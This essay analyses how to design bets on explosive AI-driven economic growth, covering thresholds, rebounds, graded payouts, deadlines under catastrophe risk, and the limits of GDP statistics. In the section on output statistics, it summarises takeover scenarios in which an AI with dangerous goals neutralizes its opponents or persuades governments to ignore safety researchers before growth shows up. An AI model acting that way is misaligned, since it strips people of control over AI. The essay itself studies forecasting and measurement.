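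The shortest doubling on the list, 15 years, ended in 1975. A four-year doubling would be nearly four times as fast, a larger step than any on the list but not far larger. Going straight to a one-year doubling would be a 15-fold speedup. This comparison favors the gradual side only modestly, because ten doublings are a small sample, the early figures are guesses, and growth stopped accelerating half a century ago. Yudkowsky could also reply that none of those doublings involved anything smarter than people.

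### Rebounds

If output falls from 100 to 85 and recovers fully the next year, growth that year is 15/85, or 17.6%. That passes a 15% threshold, though output is only back where it started. In general, full recovery in a year from a fall of d gives growth of d/(1 − d). Such a recovery produces a false win at a 15% threshold if the fall was about 13% or more, and at a 30% threshold if it was about 23% or more.

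A partial recovery from a slump can meet a growth threshold and trigger a large claim, as happened in Ukraine. In 2015 Ukraine issued securities that paid their holders when real GDP growth exceeded 3% and nominal GDP was above $125.4 billion. Ukraine's Ministry of Finance reports in *Ukraine announces successful restructuring of GDP-linked warrants* that output shrank by nearly 30% in 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion, and grew by 5.3% in 2023. That growth triggered a claim for $665 million, although output was still about a quarter below its pre-invasion level. Ukraine later swapped the securities for ordinary bonds.

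The simplest remedy is to measure growth from the previous peak. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), a contract that five bettors agreed to in August 2026, does this for US output per person. It requires output in some quarter to be at least 15% above the highest level of any quarter up to a year earlier. Under such a rule, the recovery from 85 to 100 does not count as growth.

The peak rule puts the gradual side at only a slight disadvantage. Suppose output falls 15% from a peak of 100 and AI then drives growth of 30%. Output reaches 110.5, which is only 10.5% above the old peak and fails a 15% test. If growth continues at 30%, output reaches 143.7 the next year and passes easily. The rule delays the pass by a year, which matters only if few years are left in the bet.

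Argentina used a stricter rule for the growth-linked securities it issued in 2005 and 2010. The English Court of Appeal's judgment in *Palladian Partners LP & Ors v The Republic of Argentina & Anor* (Popplewell, 2024) sets out the terms. Output had to be above a path fixed in advance and grow faster than that path during the year. An economy can regain its old peak after a long slump and still be far below such a path, so the rule also excludes slower recoveries.

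Christiano's terms hardly need such a rule, because a recovery alone could produce four years of 10% growth only if output had first fallen by about 32%. A fall that large in the world economy would take a disaster so severe that the bet would seem unimportant.

### Graded payouts

Argentina's securities also show that a small difference in growth can decide a large payment when the threshold is yes-or-no. The government refused to pay for 2013 because it put growth at 2.93% and the required rate at 3.22%. About €1.3 billion depended on the result. Investors disputed how Argentina had adjusted the required rate when it updated the prices behind its statistics, and a High Court judge ordered it to pay. Updating from 1993 to 2004 prices cut measured growth for 2008 by more than half, from 6.76% to 3.10%.

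Under the August 2026 contract, the parties use the government's third estimate of growth if the first is between 14.5% and 15.5%. That makes a mistake less likely, but someone betting on fast growth would still win nothing at 14.9% and the full amount at 15.1%.

A graded payout pays more for more growth, so narrowly missing one threshold matters less. In one version, a ladder, Ben pays Anna $1 the first time annual output exceeds its previous peak by 10%, and another $1 each for the first time it does so by 15%, 30% and 50%. On path A, she gets a dollar after each of years 4, 5, 6 and 7. If the world ended after year 6, she would already have received $3, some of it two years earlier, whereas under Christiano's terms she would have received nothing.

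In return, Anna pays Ben a price, and the fair price in dollars is the sum of the probabilities of the rungs. If Anna gives the rungs probabilities of 70%, 60%, 45% and 30%, she expects to receive $2.05. If Ben gives them 25%, 20%, 15% and 10%, he expects to pay $0.70. At a price of $1.40, Anna expects to gain 65 cents and Ben 70 cents. The drawback is that an observer learns less from the price, which could mean a 35% chance of reaching every rung, or near certainty about the first and serious doubt about the others.

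The other version pays in proportion to growth. Suppose Ben pays nothing if output rises by 20% or less in its best four years, $4 if it doubles, and a proportional amount in between. Growth of 10% a year for four years would earn Anna $1.32. Growth of 4%, 12%, 20% and 35% in the four years before a catastrophe would earn her $3.43, while a bet that required four years of growth above 10% would earn her nothing. If the statistics office revises one year's growth from 9.9% to 10.1%, the payment changes by only a cent or two.

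Neither version solves the problem with path B, where Anna gets paid although Ben's story was closer to what happened. The ladder pays her all $4 at once after the 50% year, and the proportional bet pays her $2.68. The parties could reduce this problem, but not remove it, by limiting how much any single year counts. If they treated growth above 30% as 30%, Anna's payment on path B would fall to $1.52, while on path A she would still get $3.14 after year 6 and the rest a year later.

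Making payments rise with growth doesn't prevent a rebound from triggering a large payment either. Ukraine owed 15% of the growth between 3% and 4% and 40% of any growth above 4%, and the rebound still led to a large claim. Small differences in growth can also still matter if a graded payment depends on a yes-or-no test. Argentina owed 5% of the amount by which output exceeded the fixed path, but only in years when growth passed the test, so 0.3 percentage points of growth could determine whether it owed anything.

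Finally, a graded bet needs a maximum payment. Ukraine's payments had no cap after 2025, and its finance ministry estimated that they could total between $6 billion and $20 billion by 2041. Payments on an uncapped bet on explosive growth would be even harder to predict, because the bettors disagree about whether growth could be ten times normal or more.

### What forecasters expect

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, has questions on most of these conditions. WilliamKiely (2020) asked about a doubling before 2050 in *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles*. *Will there be a complete 4 year interval* (Metaculus, 2018) and *Will a 8-year gross world product doubling complete before a 2-year doubling* (Metaculus, 2022) cover the two conditions in Christiano's definition about the order of doublings. *In which year will the world's real GDP first exceed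 130%* (Metaculus, 2020) covers the first year in which output exceeds its earlier peak by 30%.

| Event | Forecast | Forecasters | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-year doubling before 2050 | 43% | 92 | October 2025 |
| Four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling | 57% | 222 | October 2025 |
| Eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling | 61% | 45 | October 2025 |
| First year above 130% of the earlier peak | Median of January 2055 | 114 | November 2025 |

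The 57% comes closer to measuring support for the gradual view than the 43%, which doesn't distinguish gradual from sudden growth because a sudden one-year doubling would also produce a four-year doubling. The 57% is also close to Anna's 60% for several fast years, so she would have little reason to bet against these forecasters. Someone with Yudkowsky's opinions would find their odds very attractive.

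These forecasts come from few people and can change substantially within a year. In December 2024, Metaculus' forecast for *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles* was 34.4%, based on 91 forecasters. Ten months later, with 92 forecasters, it had risen by almost nine percentage points.

The forecasts also conflict with one another. Metaculus' *Will Bryan Caplan win his bet* concerns a wager that output will not exceed 130% of its previous peak by January 2043. In December 2024, 37 forecasters gave Caplan an 84.4% chance of winning, which implies a 15.6% chance of a year of explosive growth by then. But in October 2025, the lower quartile for the date of the first such year was December 2035, which implies a 25% chance that it comes at least seven years before the bet's deadline. Different people made these forecasts at different times, but a gap that large makes it risky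 to treat either as a fair price for a bet.

Forecasters expect much faster growth once AI reaches human level. In October 2025, 174 of them put a 58% chance on growth of at least 30% in at least one of the 15 years after that point, in Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020). The median forecast in Metaculus' *Five years after AGI*, where AGI means artificial general intelligence, was growth of 9.3% a year. Only 25 people had answered by October 2024, and the middle half of their combined forecast ran from 3.4% to 20.4%. A 10% threshold falls near the center of that range, so reasonable people could take either side. With a 30% threshold, a bettor who expected AI to triple the growth rate would have to bet against explosive growth.

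## Choosing the deadline

People who bet on fast growth can collect as soon as it arrives, but those who bet against it have to wait until the deadline, because growth could still come before then. Under the August 2026 contract, *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, the bettors on fast growth win as soon as an official release shows a qualifying quarter. Their opponents can't win until early 2034, when the US government first publishes its estimate for the last quarter of 2033. The contract has no clause about catastrophe, so to collect, both they and the people who owe them money must still be alive then.

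Carla expects ordinary growth, so she loses little by waiting except the use of her money. Ben thinks the world may well end before the deadline. A later deadline is worse for him in two ways, because it gives growth more time to reach the threshold and makes him less likely to be paid if it doesn't.

### A model with two risks

Let a be the yearly chance that growth meets the bet's condition, and b the yearly chance of a catastrophe that leaves nobody to pay. Both stay constant, and whichever event comes first ends the bet. The probability that neither has happened by year D is e^(−(a+b)D). In all other cases something has happened, and growth came first in a/(a+b) of them. So the probability that growth has come first by year D is:

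a/(a+b) × (1 − e^(−(a+b)D))

Strictly, a and b are continuous rates, so a b of 5% means a 4.9% chance over a full year.

David holds a milder version of Ben's view. He puts a at 1% and b at 5%, so he thinks catastrophe is five times as likely as fast growth to come first.

| Deadline | Growth first | Catastrophe first | Neither | Growth's share of the cases where someone can collect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
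| 8 years | 6.4% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 9% |
| 20 years | 11.6% | 58.2% | 30.1% | 28% |
| 40 years | 15.2% | 75.8% | 9.1% | 63% |

The last column leaves out cases where catastrophe comes first and neither side pays. Each entry is the chance of growth divided by the chance that catastrophe has not come first. At 20 years, that is 11.6/41.8, or 28%.

David gives growth at most a one in six chance of coming before a catastrophe, however long the bet runs. But the longer it runs, the less likely it is that neither happens, so growth's share of the cases where someone gets paid keeps rising toward 100%. With no deadline, David could only lose the bet.

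### How the odds hide the disagreement

Suppose somebody offers David a 20-year bet at an implied probability of 25%, the odds in Christiano's 2022 offer. He would win $1 if fast growth didn't come and lose $3 if it did. He thinks such growth is only 12% likely, so he would expect to gain 53 cents if he could always collect his winnings. But he collects only in the 30% of cases where neither event happens, and he pays $3 in the 12% where growth comes, so on average he loses about 5 cents.

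David would do better betting on growth. If he stakes $1 to win $3, he expects to gain 5 cents even though he considers fast growth improbable, because a catastrophe would usually keep him from having to pay. An outsider who saw him make that bet would infer that he puts the probability of fast growth above 25%, when his real figure is less than half that. Finding him an opponent who shares his views wouldn't help, since both would want to bet on growth.

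With an eight-year deadline and the same odds, David is glad to bet against growth and expects to gain 43 cents. He stops being willing when growth's share of the paying cases reaches the implied probability q, which happens after

D = ln(1 + q/(1−q) × (a+b)/a) / (a+b)

years. For David that is 18.3 years at 25% and 15.3 years at 20%.

### How far early settlement repairs this

If an early-settlement clause is triggered in half of the catastrophes, David can collect in another 29% of cases. Growth's share of the cases where the bet pays out at 20 years then falls from 28% to about 16%, much closer to his actual estimate of 12%. The remaining gap comes from catastrophes that arrive without enough warning to trigger the clause.

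David would accept the 25% bet even if the clause took effect in far fewer than half of catastrophes. He breaks even at 8% if a dollar paid at that stage is as useful to him as any other. If the clause takes effect in half of catastrophes, he breaks even when he values that dollar at 17 cents. Ben needed better terms because he thinks catastrophe is more likely than David does, and because David expects the danger to be more spread out.

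The fraction is a guess. In his November 2026 lectures, Christiano thought that people following AI closely had already seen roughly what they might expect to see shortly before something really bad happened. That is some warning, but it would hardly persuade an opponent that no time remained for growth.

A bet can also pay out on a catastrophe that people survive. Holden Karnofsky, who expects AI to make the world extremely strange, wins his 20-year bet with Caplan if there is either a boom or a catastrophe big enough to halve world output. Karnofsky's side suits David much better than a bet against growth, but it also underpays him. David thinks there is a 70% chance that growth or catastrophe will come within 20 years. If people survive one catastrophe in ten with their debts intact, his side wins in only 37% of the cases where anyone pays.

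### When the chances are not constant

David's 5% is close to Christiano's recent estimates. Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026), written in September, puts the risk of losing control of AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. Those figures imply about 6% in each of the second and third years, so his estimate of the yearly risk rises at first. He offered them as a rough statement of his beliefs, not based on a precise model.

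The model's results depend heavily on the risk of catastrophe after those first few years. Suppose David instead expects a 30% chance of catastrophe by the end of 2029 and none afterwards, perhaps because people will have learned to control AI by then. With *a* still at 1%, he gives growth a 12% chance of coming first by the end of 2044, almost the same as before. But growth now makes up only 17% of the paying cases, so he would be glad to bet against it at 25%. A distant deadline is worst for people who expect the danger to last. Someone who expects it to pass within a few years faces nearly the same risk of going unpaid with a 2033 deadline as with a 2044 one.

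Assuming the same chance each year also fits some growth conditions badly. A bet that requires four years of fast growth can't pay out in its first three years, however quickly AI develops, whereas a bet that requires a single year of 15% growth could pay out early.

In the model, money is equally useful in every world where someone pays, though a dollar may buy less happiness in an enormous boom than in an ordinary year. Every catastrophe in the model also ends all debts. But Christiano defines a takeover as AI systems deciding what happens on Earth, with people no longer able to stop them. He thinks many people would quite likely die, but some takeovers might leave the bettors alive and even able to pay each other.

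### Near and far deadlines

Anna, Ben and Carla gave their probabilities for several years of very fast growth before 2040. The same model can be used to calculate their probabilities for other deadlines, counting from the start of 2027. For Ben, a is about 1.5% and b is about 11%. For simplicity, Anna and Carla ignore the chance of a catastrophe before the growth.

| Deadline | Anna's chance of growth | Carla's chance of growth | Ben's chance of growth | Lowest implied probability at which Ben would bet against growth |
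|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2033 | 39% | 3% | 7% | 15% |
| End of 2039 | 60% | 5% | 10% | 33% |
| End of 2044 | 72% | 7% | 11% | 51% |

Anna gains a lot from a late deadline, since a boom in 2036 would come too late to win her a bet that ends in 2033. If her condition requires several years of growth, that growth has to start well before the deadline. A four-year run, for example, must begin by the start of 2030 to finish by the end of 2033.

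How much Anna has to give up for the extra time depends on her opponent. Moving the deadline from 2033 to 2044 raises Carla's estimate by only four percentage points, so Carla should agree to it in return for slightly better odds, plus something for the longer wait. Ben's estimate rises by the same four points, but he would demand far better odds. Anna and Ben could still make a deal at 60% with a 2044 deadline. Anyone who saw only the terms would assume they both thought fast growth about as likely as not.

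An early deadline is much better for Ben. If Anna stakes $1 against his $4, an implied probability of 20%, moving the deadline from the end of 2039 to the end of 2033 turns his average loss of 20 cents into an average gain of 13 cents. He would accept the bet with a deadline up to late 2035 and refuse it with a later one. So someone who fears a sudden catastrophe can reasonably take the odds in the August 2026 contract, even without an early-settlement clause, unless they expect the catastrophe very soon.

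Carla is likely to win at any of these dates, and she would be paid sooner with an early deadline. But winning in 2033 would prove less, because Anna gave a 61% chance that there would be no boom by then. Carla would deserve only 1.6 times as much weight as Anna after that win, compared with 3.3 times if there were still no boom by the end of 2044.

A bet with a nearby deadline tests how soon AI will transform the economy more than whether it eventually will. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the AI researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that AI will be more competent than any human expert before 2029, while his opponent, Kokotajlo, gives more than 50%. But Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. If growth followed automation fairly quickly, he could sensibly bet against a boom by 2033 and for one by 2045.

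### When forecasts move during the bet

The parties to a bet keep revising their expectations after they have fixed its deadline. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads, has changed its forecasts several times in less than two years. In April 2025 it published a scenario in which AI took over its own development in 2027. That December it moved its forecast for superintelligence to 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. By April 2026 its forecasts were moving earlier again. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months.

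On August 16, 2026, as the five bettors were finishing the terms of their 2033 contract, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines were only slightly shorter and that they were somewhat more confident in them. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave a 50% chance that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029.

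Less than three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that such AI would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Their main new evidence was an estimate by the evaluation group METR that the AI company Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of AI. Even the group's most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance to that much acceleration from AI by November.

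These dates are for inventions, and growth would follow later. Lifland's median for the superhuman researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. Suppose that 15% growth comes four years after the invention. It would then come in 2034 under the old forecast, just too late for the August contract, and in 2031 under the new one, which is early enough. Matthew Barnett, who expects AI to speed up growth enormously, has a bet with a deadline of January 1, 2043 (Bet On It, *Explosive Growth Bet*), and growth would come in time for it under either forecast. A change in forecast like this should therefore affect the value of a 2033 bet between Anna and Carla more than a 2043 or 2045 one.

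The effect is reversed for someone with the abrupt view. Christiano's estimates also moved quickly. In September he put the risk over the next year at 4%. In November he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that it looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". In his lectures that month, he described a high risk of takeover over three years, with much of it more than a year away. Those three years end in late 2029, before any of the bets on economic growth with deadlines between 2033 and 2045 could pay the side betting against that growth.

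The next table keeps David's 1% chance of growth and raises his b. At 20% a year, the risk over three years is close to the 50% chance that Christiano gave for a world that builds AI as fast as it can. Each cell gives the chance that growth comes before the deadline, followed by that outcome's share of the cases where someone can collect.

| Catastrophe per year | Catastrophe within three years | End of 2033 | January 1, 2043 | End of 2044 |
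|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 6%, 8% | 10%, 21% | 11%, 24% |
| 10% | 26% | 5%, 10% | 8%, 30% | 8%, 36% |
| 20% | 45% | 4%, 14% | 5%, 57% | 5%, 67% |

With b at 5%, David roughly breaks even on a bet against growth at 25% with a deadline at the end of 2044. If b doubles to 10%, he becomes more confident that growth won't come first, but he expects to lose about 10 cents for each dollar he could win, so news that supports his theory makes his bet worse. A deadline at the end of 2033 protects him from most of this effect. At an implied probability of 20%, he expects to profit even when b is 20%.

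The bottom row probably exaggerates the problem, because it keeps a very high risk going for 18 years. Christiano hoped that the real risk would be much lower than a coin flip, since he didn't expect the world to take the fastest path. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a commentary on the November forecasts, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. He also points out that a deliberate slowdown would make timelines longer. A slowdown would reduce both a and b, and in this model halving both has the same effect as halving the time to the deadline. The slowdown would help David, but Anna's 2033 deadline might pass before the boom she had correctly predicted.

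Letting either side buy its way out of the bet is better than changing the deadline whenever forecasts move. Parties who did the latter would have pushed the deadline back in December 2025 and brought it forward again a few months later, and they would have lost the advantage of committing in advance. If both sides come to agree on a new probability, the fair price of a buyout is the change in probability multiplied by the total stakes. Suppose Anna staked $1 against Carla's $4 at 20%, and both now think the chance is 35%. Carla should pay 0.15 × $5, or 75 cents, to cancel the bet. If they still disagree about the probability, they still have a reason to bet and can leave the bet in place.

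### Paying by the year

Yearly payments would remove most of the deadline's effect on the odds. Anna pays Ben a small premium for every year that passes without fast growth, and he pays her a lump sum if the growth comes. The premiums stop when fast growth occurs, a catastrophe happens or the deadline arrives, whichever comes first.

In the two-risk model, the fair premium for a lump sum of $1 is *a* dollars per year, regardless of *b* and *D*. A catastrophe ends Ben's income from premiums, but it also ends his risk of having to pay the lump sum, and the two effects cancel exactly if he receives the premiums continuously. David would ask for at least 1 cent a year whether he put the danger at 5% or 20%, and whether the bet ended in 2033 or 2045. Anna's 60% chance of growth by the end of 2039 is equivalent to about 7% a year, so she would pay up to 7 cents. The gap between 1 cent and 7 cents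 shows how much they disagree about growth, which the odds on a 20-year bet would obscure.

Anna has to make regular payments while she waits, and trust that her opponent will still have the lump sum many years later. The premium also doesn't show whether someone expects a catastrophe. Carla would ask for about 0.4 cents a year and David for 1 cent, though he expects the world to end and she doesn't.

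## Whether output statistics would show a takeoff in time

Every bet on growth depends on output figures, and these could fail to show a takeoff in time. A catastrophe could come before growth rises, growth could stay modest while technology advances explosively, or the figures could arrive so late that the winner no longer has any use for the money.

### Catastrophe before growth

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, argued that world output is a poor guide to what matters in an AI takeoff. He cared most about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, which could happen before anyone has died. He saw a good chance that this point would come years before world economic growth rose noticeably, which he defined as reaching 9% a year or more. In a later review of the post, he called that order the more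 likely one.

He reasoned that growth and takeover are both effects of AI, but perhaps of different abilities and after different delays. To speed up the world economy, AI probably has to be cheaper than people in a great many jobs, and companies have to design products, build factories and displace established competitors. One very clever system might be enough to become the power behind a political faction, even if it cost a million dollars a day to run. Conquest can also be quick, as when Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. An AI with dangerous goals might not need to conquer anything. In 2020 its only opponents would have been a small group of researchers, and it could have won by persuading governments to keep ignoring them.

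Two of Kokotajlo's scenarios would give odd results in a bet. In one, companies take years to deploy new technology widely. Everyone can see AI improving, and many people are alarmed, but growth then jumps from 3% to 300% without stopping at 30%. Anna, who holds the gradual view, would be right about the technology but lose any bet that required several years of fast growth. In the other, a government and a company build a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. It soon neutralizes its opponents, but its cost and a shortage of computing power slow its effect on the economy, so world output doubles over four years before it doubles in one. Anna would win a bet on that sequence, even though the takeover was about as sudden as Ben had feared.

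Someone who wins a growth bet after the point of no return could still spend the money, at least for a while. But many people who bet on AI takeoff would want to use their winnings to make AI safer, which would no longer be possible. For them, the bet can pay too late even if everyone is alive and the loser pays promptly.

Kokotajlo offered European colonialism as a precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world growth did not pick up much until around 1850. Christiano objected to this example, and Kokotajlo takes the objection seriously. Growth in the leading countries had started to change earlier. The Maddison Project estimates that Britain's population grew by 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500 and by 0.39% a year over the next two centuries. A bet on the leading country's output would therefore have reflected the change sooner than a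 bet on world output, and the same may be true of AI.

The comments under *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* mostly add to Kokotajlo's case. One commenter quotes a growth textbook in which Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt write that inventions such as the steam engine and the computer can at first reduce output, because firms have to reorganize around them. Another points out that an AI might build tiny robots without ever paying anyone, and that this work would not appear in GDP. A third puts the chance that language models will not push annual growth above 20% within ten years at about 80%, but also sees about an 80% chance of serious harm from AI persuasion in that time.

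Christiano still expected growth to accelerate before the point of no return, because he thought companies would develop AI products much faster than they developed earlier ones. They could deploy a system and speed up the economy in the months or years before a substantially better one arrived. So the two men disagree mainly about whether businesses can put AI to use faster than researchers can improve it. So far, US growth has stayed ordinary while AI has advanced very quickly. This is only weak evidence for Kokotajlo's view, because Christiano's argument concerns systems that need much less help from people than today's.

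### Slow growth during a technological explosion

Even if people keep control of AI, technology could improve enormously without much effect on measured growth. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, shows how this follows from the way economists construct real GDP. Tons of wheat and hours of music have no common unit, so economists average their growth rates, giving each good a weight equal to its share of spending:

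real growth = (share of good 1 × growth of good 1) + (share of good 2 × growth of good 2) + …

If a good accounts for 20% of spending and its quantity rises by 1%, it adds 0.2 percentage points to growth.

Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, imagines an economy that produces only food and produces 5% more of it each year, so real growth is 5%. Then somebody invents string quartets, whose output grows only 1% a year once there are more than a few of them. People soon have so much food that more of it adds little, so its relative price falls and they spend a growing share of their money on music.

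| Share of spending on string quartets | Real growth |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 25% | 4% |
| 50% | 3% |
| 75% | 2% |
| Approaching 100% | Approaching 1% |

After quartets are invented, everyone has as much food as they would have had without them, and music as well. People are better off, but growth falls toward 1%. If the quartets then disappeared, real GDP would fall and end up lower than if nobody had ever invented them, even though people would have the same amount of food.

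Now suppose AI raises the growth rate of food production tenfold, to 50% a year, when quartets already take 95% of spending. Overall growth is 0.05 × 50% + 0.95 × 1%, or about 3.5%. Anna would lose a bet with any of the usual thresholds.

More careful measurement would not change this. Critics often say that GDP leaves out free software and undervalues new products. In principle, economists could correct for that by asking people how much money they would accept to give up these goods, but Trammell's example already assumes perfect data. The average works well as a measure of prosperity if people divide their spending among goods in the same proportions however rich they are. In practice, those proportions change with wealth, and a billionaire spends a smaller share on basic calories than someone who is starving.

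### How much this should worry a bettor

*The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* (Trammell 2025) applies the idea to AI. In its example, growth starts at 2% a year. A breakthrough then automates everything and makes a new good possible, and productivity grows 30% a year for 14 years. After that, output of the old good doubles every year, but productivity in making the new one stops improving. By then the old good is only 1/67 of spending, so GDP grows by 100%/67, or 1.5% a year. Anna would have won every kind of bet long before this slowdown, during the 14 years of 30% growth. The effect could make her lose only if spending shifts to slow-growing goods early in the takeoff.

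Jess Riedel replied under the post that this is mostly Baumol's cost disease, in which goods that improve slowly take up a growing share of people's spending. Riedel argued that whether it happens depends on what people want, and that there is little reason to expect automation to cause it. Trammell agreed that the effect was basically Baumol's. But economists usually answer Baumol's argument by saying that robots will eventually do everything, including the slow-growing work, and in Trammell's example growth slows even then. He also said he would be surprised if the effect alone outweighed automation's boost to growth. It could even add to the boost if the new goods grow faster than average.

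By August 2026 he gave about a one in three chance that something in fixed supply, such as land, natural resources or the human touch, would permanently hold growth to no more than ten times its present rate. In the other two thirds of cases, where machines can produce everything that matters, his central estimate was that growth would peak six or seven orders of magnitude above today's rate. His range was wide, though, and even then he left a one in four chance of a peak no higher than ten times today's rate. The total chance of such a low peak is 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/4), or one half.

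Ten times today's world growth is roughly 30% a year. His estimates have no deadline, and he defines a peak as a rate that lasts until output has risen about tenfold, so they don't translate directly into odds for a bet. But they suggest that a 30% threshold is risky for Anna even if she is right about AI. A 10% threshold is much safer. In 2025 Trammell thought it much more likely than not that sufficiently advanced AI would eventually push world growth above 10%, the rate that several East Asian economies sustained while catching up with richer countries.

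John Wentworth, in an essay that another commenter quoted to Trammell, went further and argued that real GDP would look smooth even after a massive jump in AI. His reasoning was that statisticians would use prices from after the jump, when whatever AI makes has become cheap and so gets little weight. But the US figures combine prices from before and after. Suppose half of all spending goes on goods whose output rises a hundredfold in a year while their prices fall to a hundredth, and nothing else changes. Total output rises about 50-fold at the old prices and doubles at the new ones. The official method takes the geometric mean of the two and reports a tenfold rise. A jump that affected a large part of people's spending within a year or two would therefore be very visible, if GDP figures were still being published.

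### Counting the AI economy separately

Official figures may also understate what AI itself produces. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates that output for the United States by treating AI as if it were an island that imports electricity and human labor and exports answers. The island's "AI GDP" is the value of what it produces, including the training of new models, minus its imports.

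They start from data centers' electricity use, work out how much computing the chips can do with it, and value that computing at rental prices. Then they adjust for quality. The price per unit of text for a given level of AI performance fell by about 97% a year. But models also wrote longer answers, so the effective price fell by only about 94% a year, and a dollar bought roughly 16 times as much as the year before.

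| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI GDP in current dollars | $42 billion | $102 billion | $251 billion |
| AI GDP in 2023 dollars | $42 billion | $1.1 trillion | $31.2 trillion |
| Real growth | | 2,600% | 2,658% |

The $31.2 trillion is about as much as the US economy produces in a year, but Americans spent much less than that on AI in 2025. Nobody would have bought most of those answers at 2023 prices. Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that higher test scores may not translate into economic value. They also had to assume that companies divide their computing equally between training and serving customers, and that profit margins stay stable.

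AI GDP can't simply replace ordinary GDP in a bet. It has already grown by more than 2,600% in a year, so Anna would have won at any threshold in use, while Carla could fairly point out that ordinary life had hardly changed. They could instead bet on AI's share of total spending, which needs no adjustment for quality. In 2025 that share was under 1% of US output. If AI GDP kept growing by about 145% a year in current dollars and the rest of the economy by 5%, the share would be just under 10% in 2028 and above 10% in 2029. But an investment bubble could also raise the share that much, and since no government publishes the figure, they would have to rely on a few researchers to keep calculating it.

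A more modest remedy is to correct ordinary GDP for the quality of AI. Korinek and McKelvey calculate that this would have added at most two percentage points to US growth in 2024 and four in 2025, too little to bring growth to Christiano's 10%. If the correction kept doubling each year, it would reach 16 points in 2027 and could decide a bet by itself. *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) notes that quality adjustment has limits for this purpose because GDP measures market transactions.

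Smaller price adjustments already change the official growth figures. In November 2026 the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) raised its estimate of third-quarter growth from 3.4% to 4.3%. Software investment contributed most to the revision, mainly because another agency had revised its software prices, according to The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026).

Korinek and McKelvey expect AI prices to fall more slowly if AI becomes a good substitute for human workers. Its rapid but previously hidden growth could then begin to register in GDP, perhaps abruptly, even if the technology had improved steadily for years. Anna would be right about AI, but she might lose a bet that required four years of fast growth because too few years remained before the deadline.

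### How late the figures arrive

BEA publishes three estimates of each quarter's growth, about one, two and three months after the quarter ends. Every September it revises at least the last five years of estimates, and about every five years it makes a larger revision that can change its definitions and methods. BEA's *GDP Price Index* (2026), which lists recent releases, shows how much the early estimates can change.

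| Quarter | First estimate | Second | Third | Later revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 0.5% | |
| Q1 2026 | 2.0% | 1.6% | 2.1% | 2.5% |
| Q2 2026 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 2.2% | |

Quarterly GDP growth is given here as an annual rate, meaning the growth there would be if the quarter's pace lasted a year. BEA's *Comparisons of Revisions to Real GDP* (2023) reports an average change, up or down, of 0.5 percentage points from the first estimate to the second and 0.6 from the first to the third. *Revisions to Gross Domestic Product, Gross Domestic Income, and Their Major Components* (Fixler, de Francisco and Schaaf, 2024) compared the first estimates for 1999 to 2022 with the latest ones and found an average change of 1.2 points.

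Such revisions matter less to a bet than their size suggests, because a change of 1.2 points in a quarter's annual rate moves the level of output by only about 0.3%. If a bet compares output with its level a year earlier, the revision might turn growth of 15.0% into 15.3% or 14.7%. A difference that small could change the result of a close bet, but it would hardly hide a boom.

Revisions could be much larger during a takeoff. Fixler and colleagues explain that BEA bases its first estimates on partial data and fills the gaps by projecting past trends. This works when trends continue, but if growth suddenly rose to 30%, the projections would pull the first estimate toward the old rate at a time when Anna needed an accurate figure quickly.

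A government can also stop publishing statistics for a while. The 2025 shutdown canceled the estimate of third-quarter growth that BEA had planned for October 30. *Gross Domestic Product, 3rd Quarter 2025 (Initial Estimate) and Corporate Profits (Preliminary)* (2025) contained the first figure and came out on December 23, twelve weeks after the quarter ended.

World figures take longer to arrive. The International Monetary Fund publishes its main estimates every April and October, with updates in January and July. In January many countries have not yet reported on the previous year, so the world total is partly a forecast. The World Bank usually adds a year's figures to its database around the following July. Governments revise their own figures at different times, so the world total has no final version. The IMF's headline growth rate adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries, which gives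 those countries more weight. It is usually higher than the World Bank's rate, which uses market exchange rates. A bet on "world growth" should specify which rate and which edition it uses.

Suppose output has been growing by 3% a year and begins to grow at a steady 30% on January 1, 2030.

| Condition | First period that meets it | First US figure | First full world figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter's output 15% above a year earlier | July to September 2030 | Late October 2030 | None |
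| Calendar-year growth above 15% | 2030 | Late January 2031 | April to July 2031 |
| Calendar-year growth of 30% | 2031 | Late January 2032 | April to July 2032 |
| Four calendar years above 10% | 2030 to 2033 | Late January 2034 | April to July 2034 |

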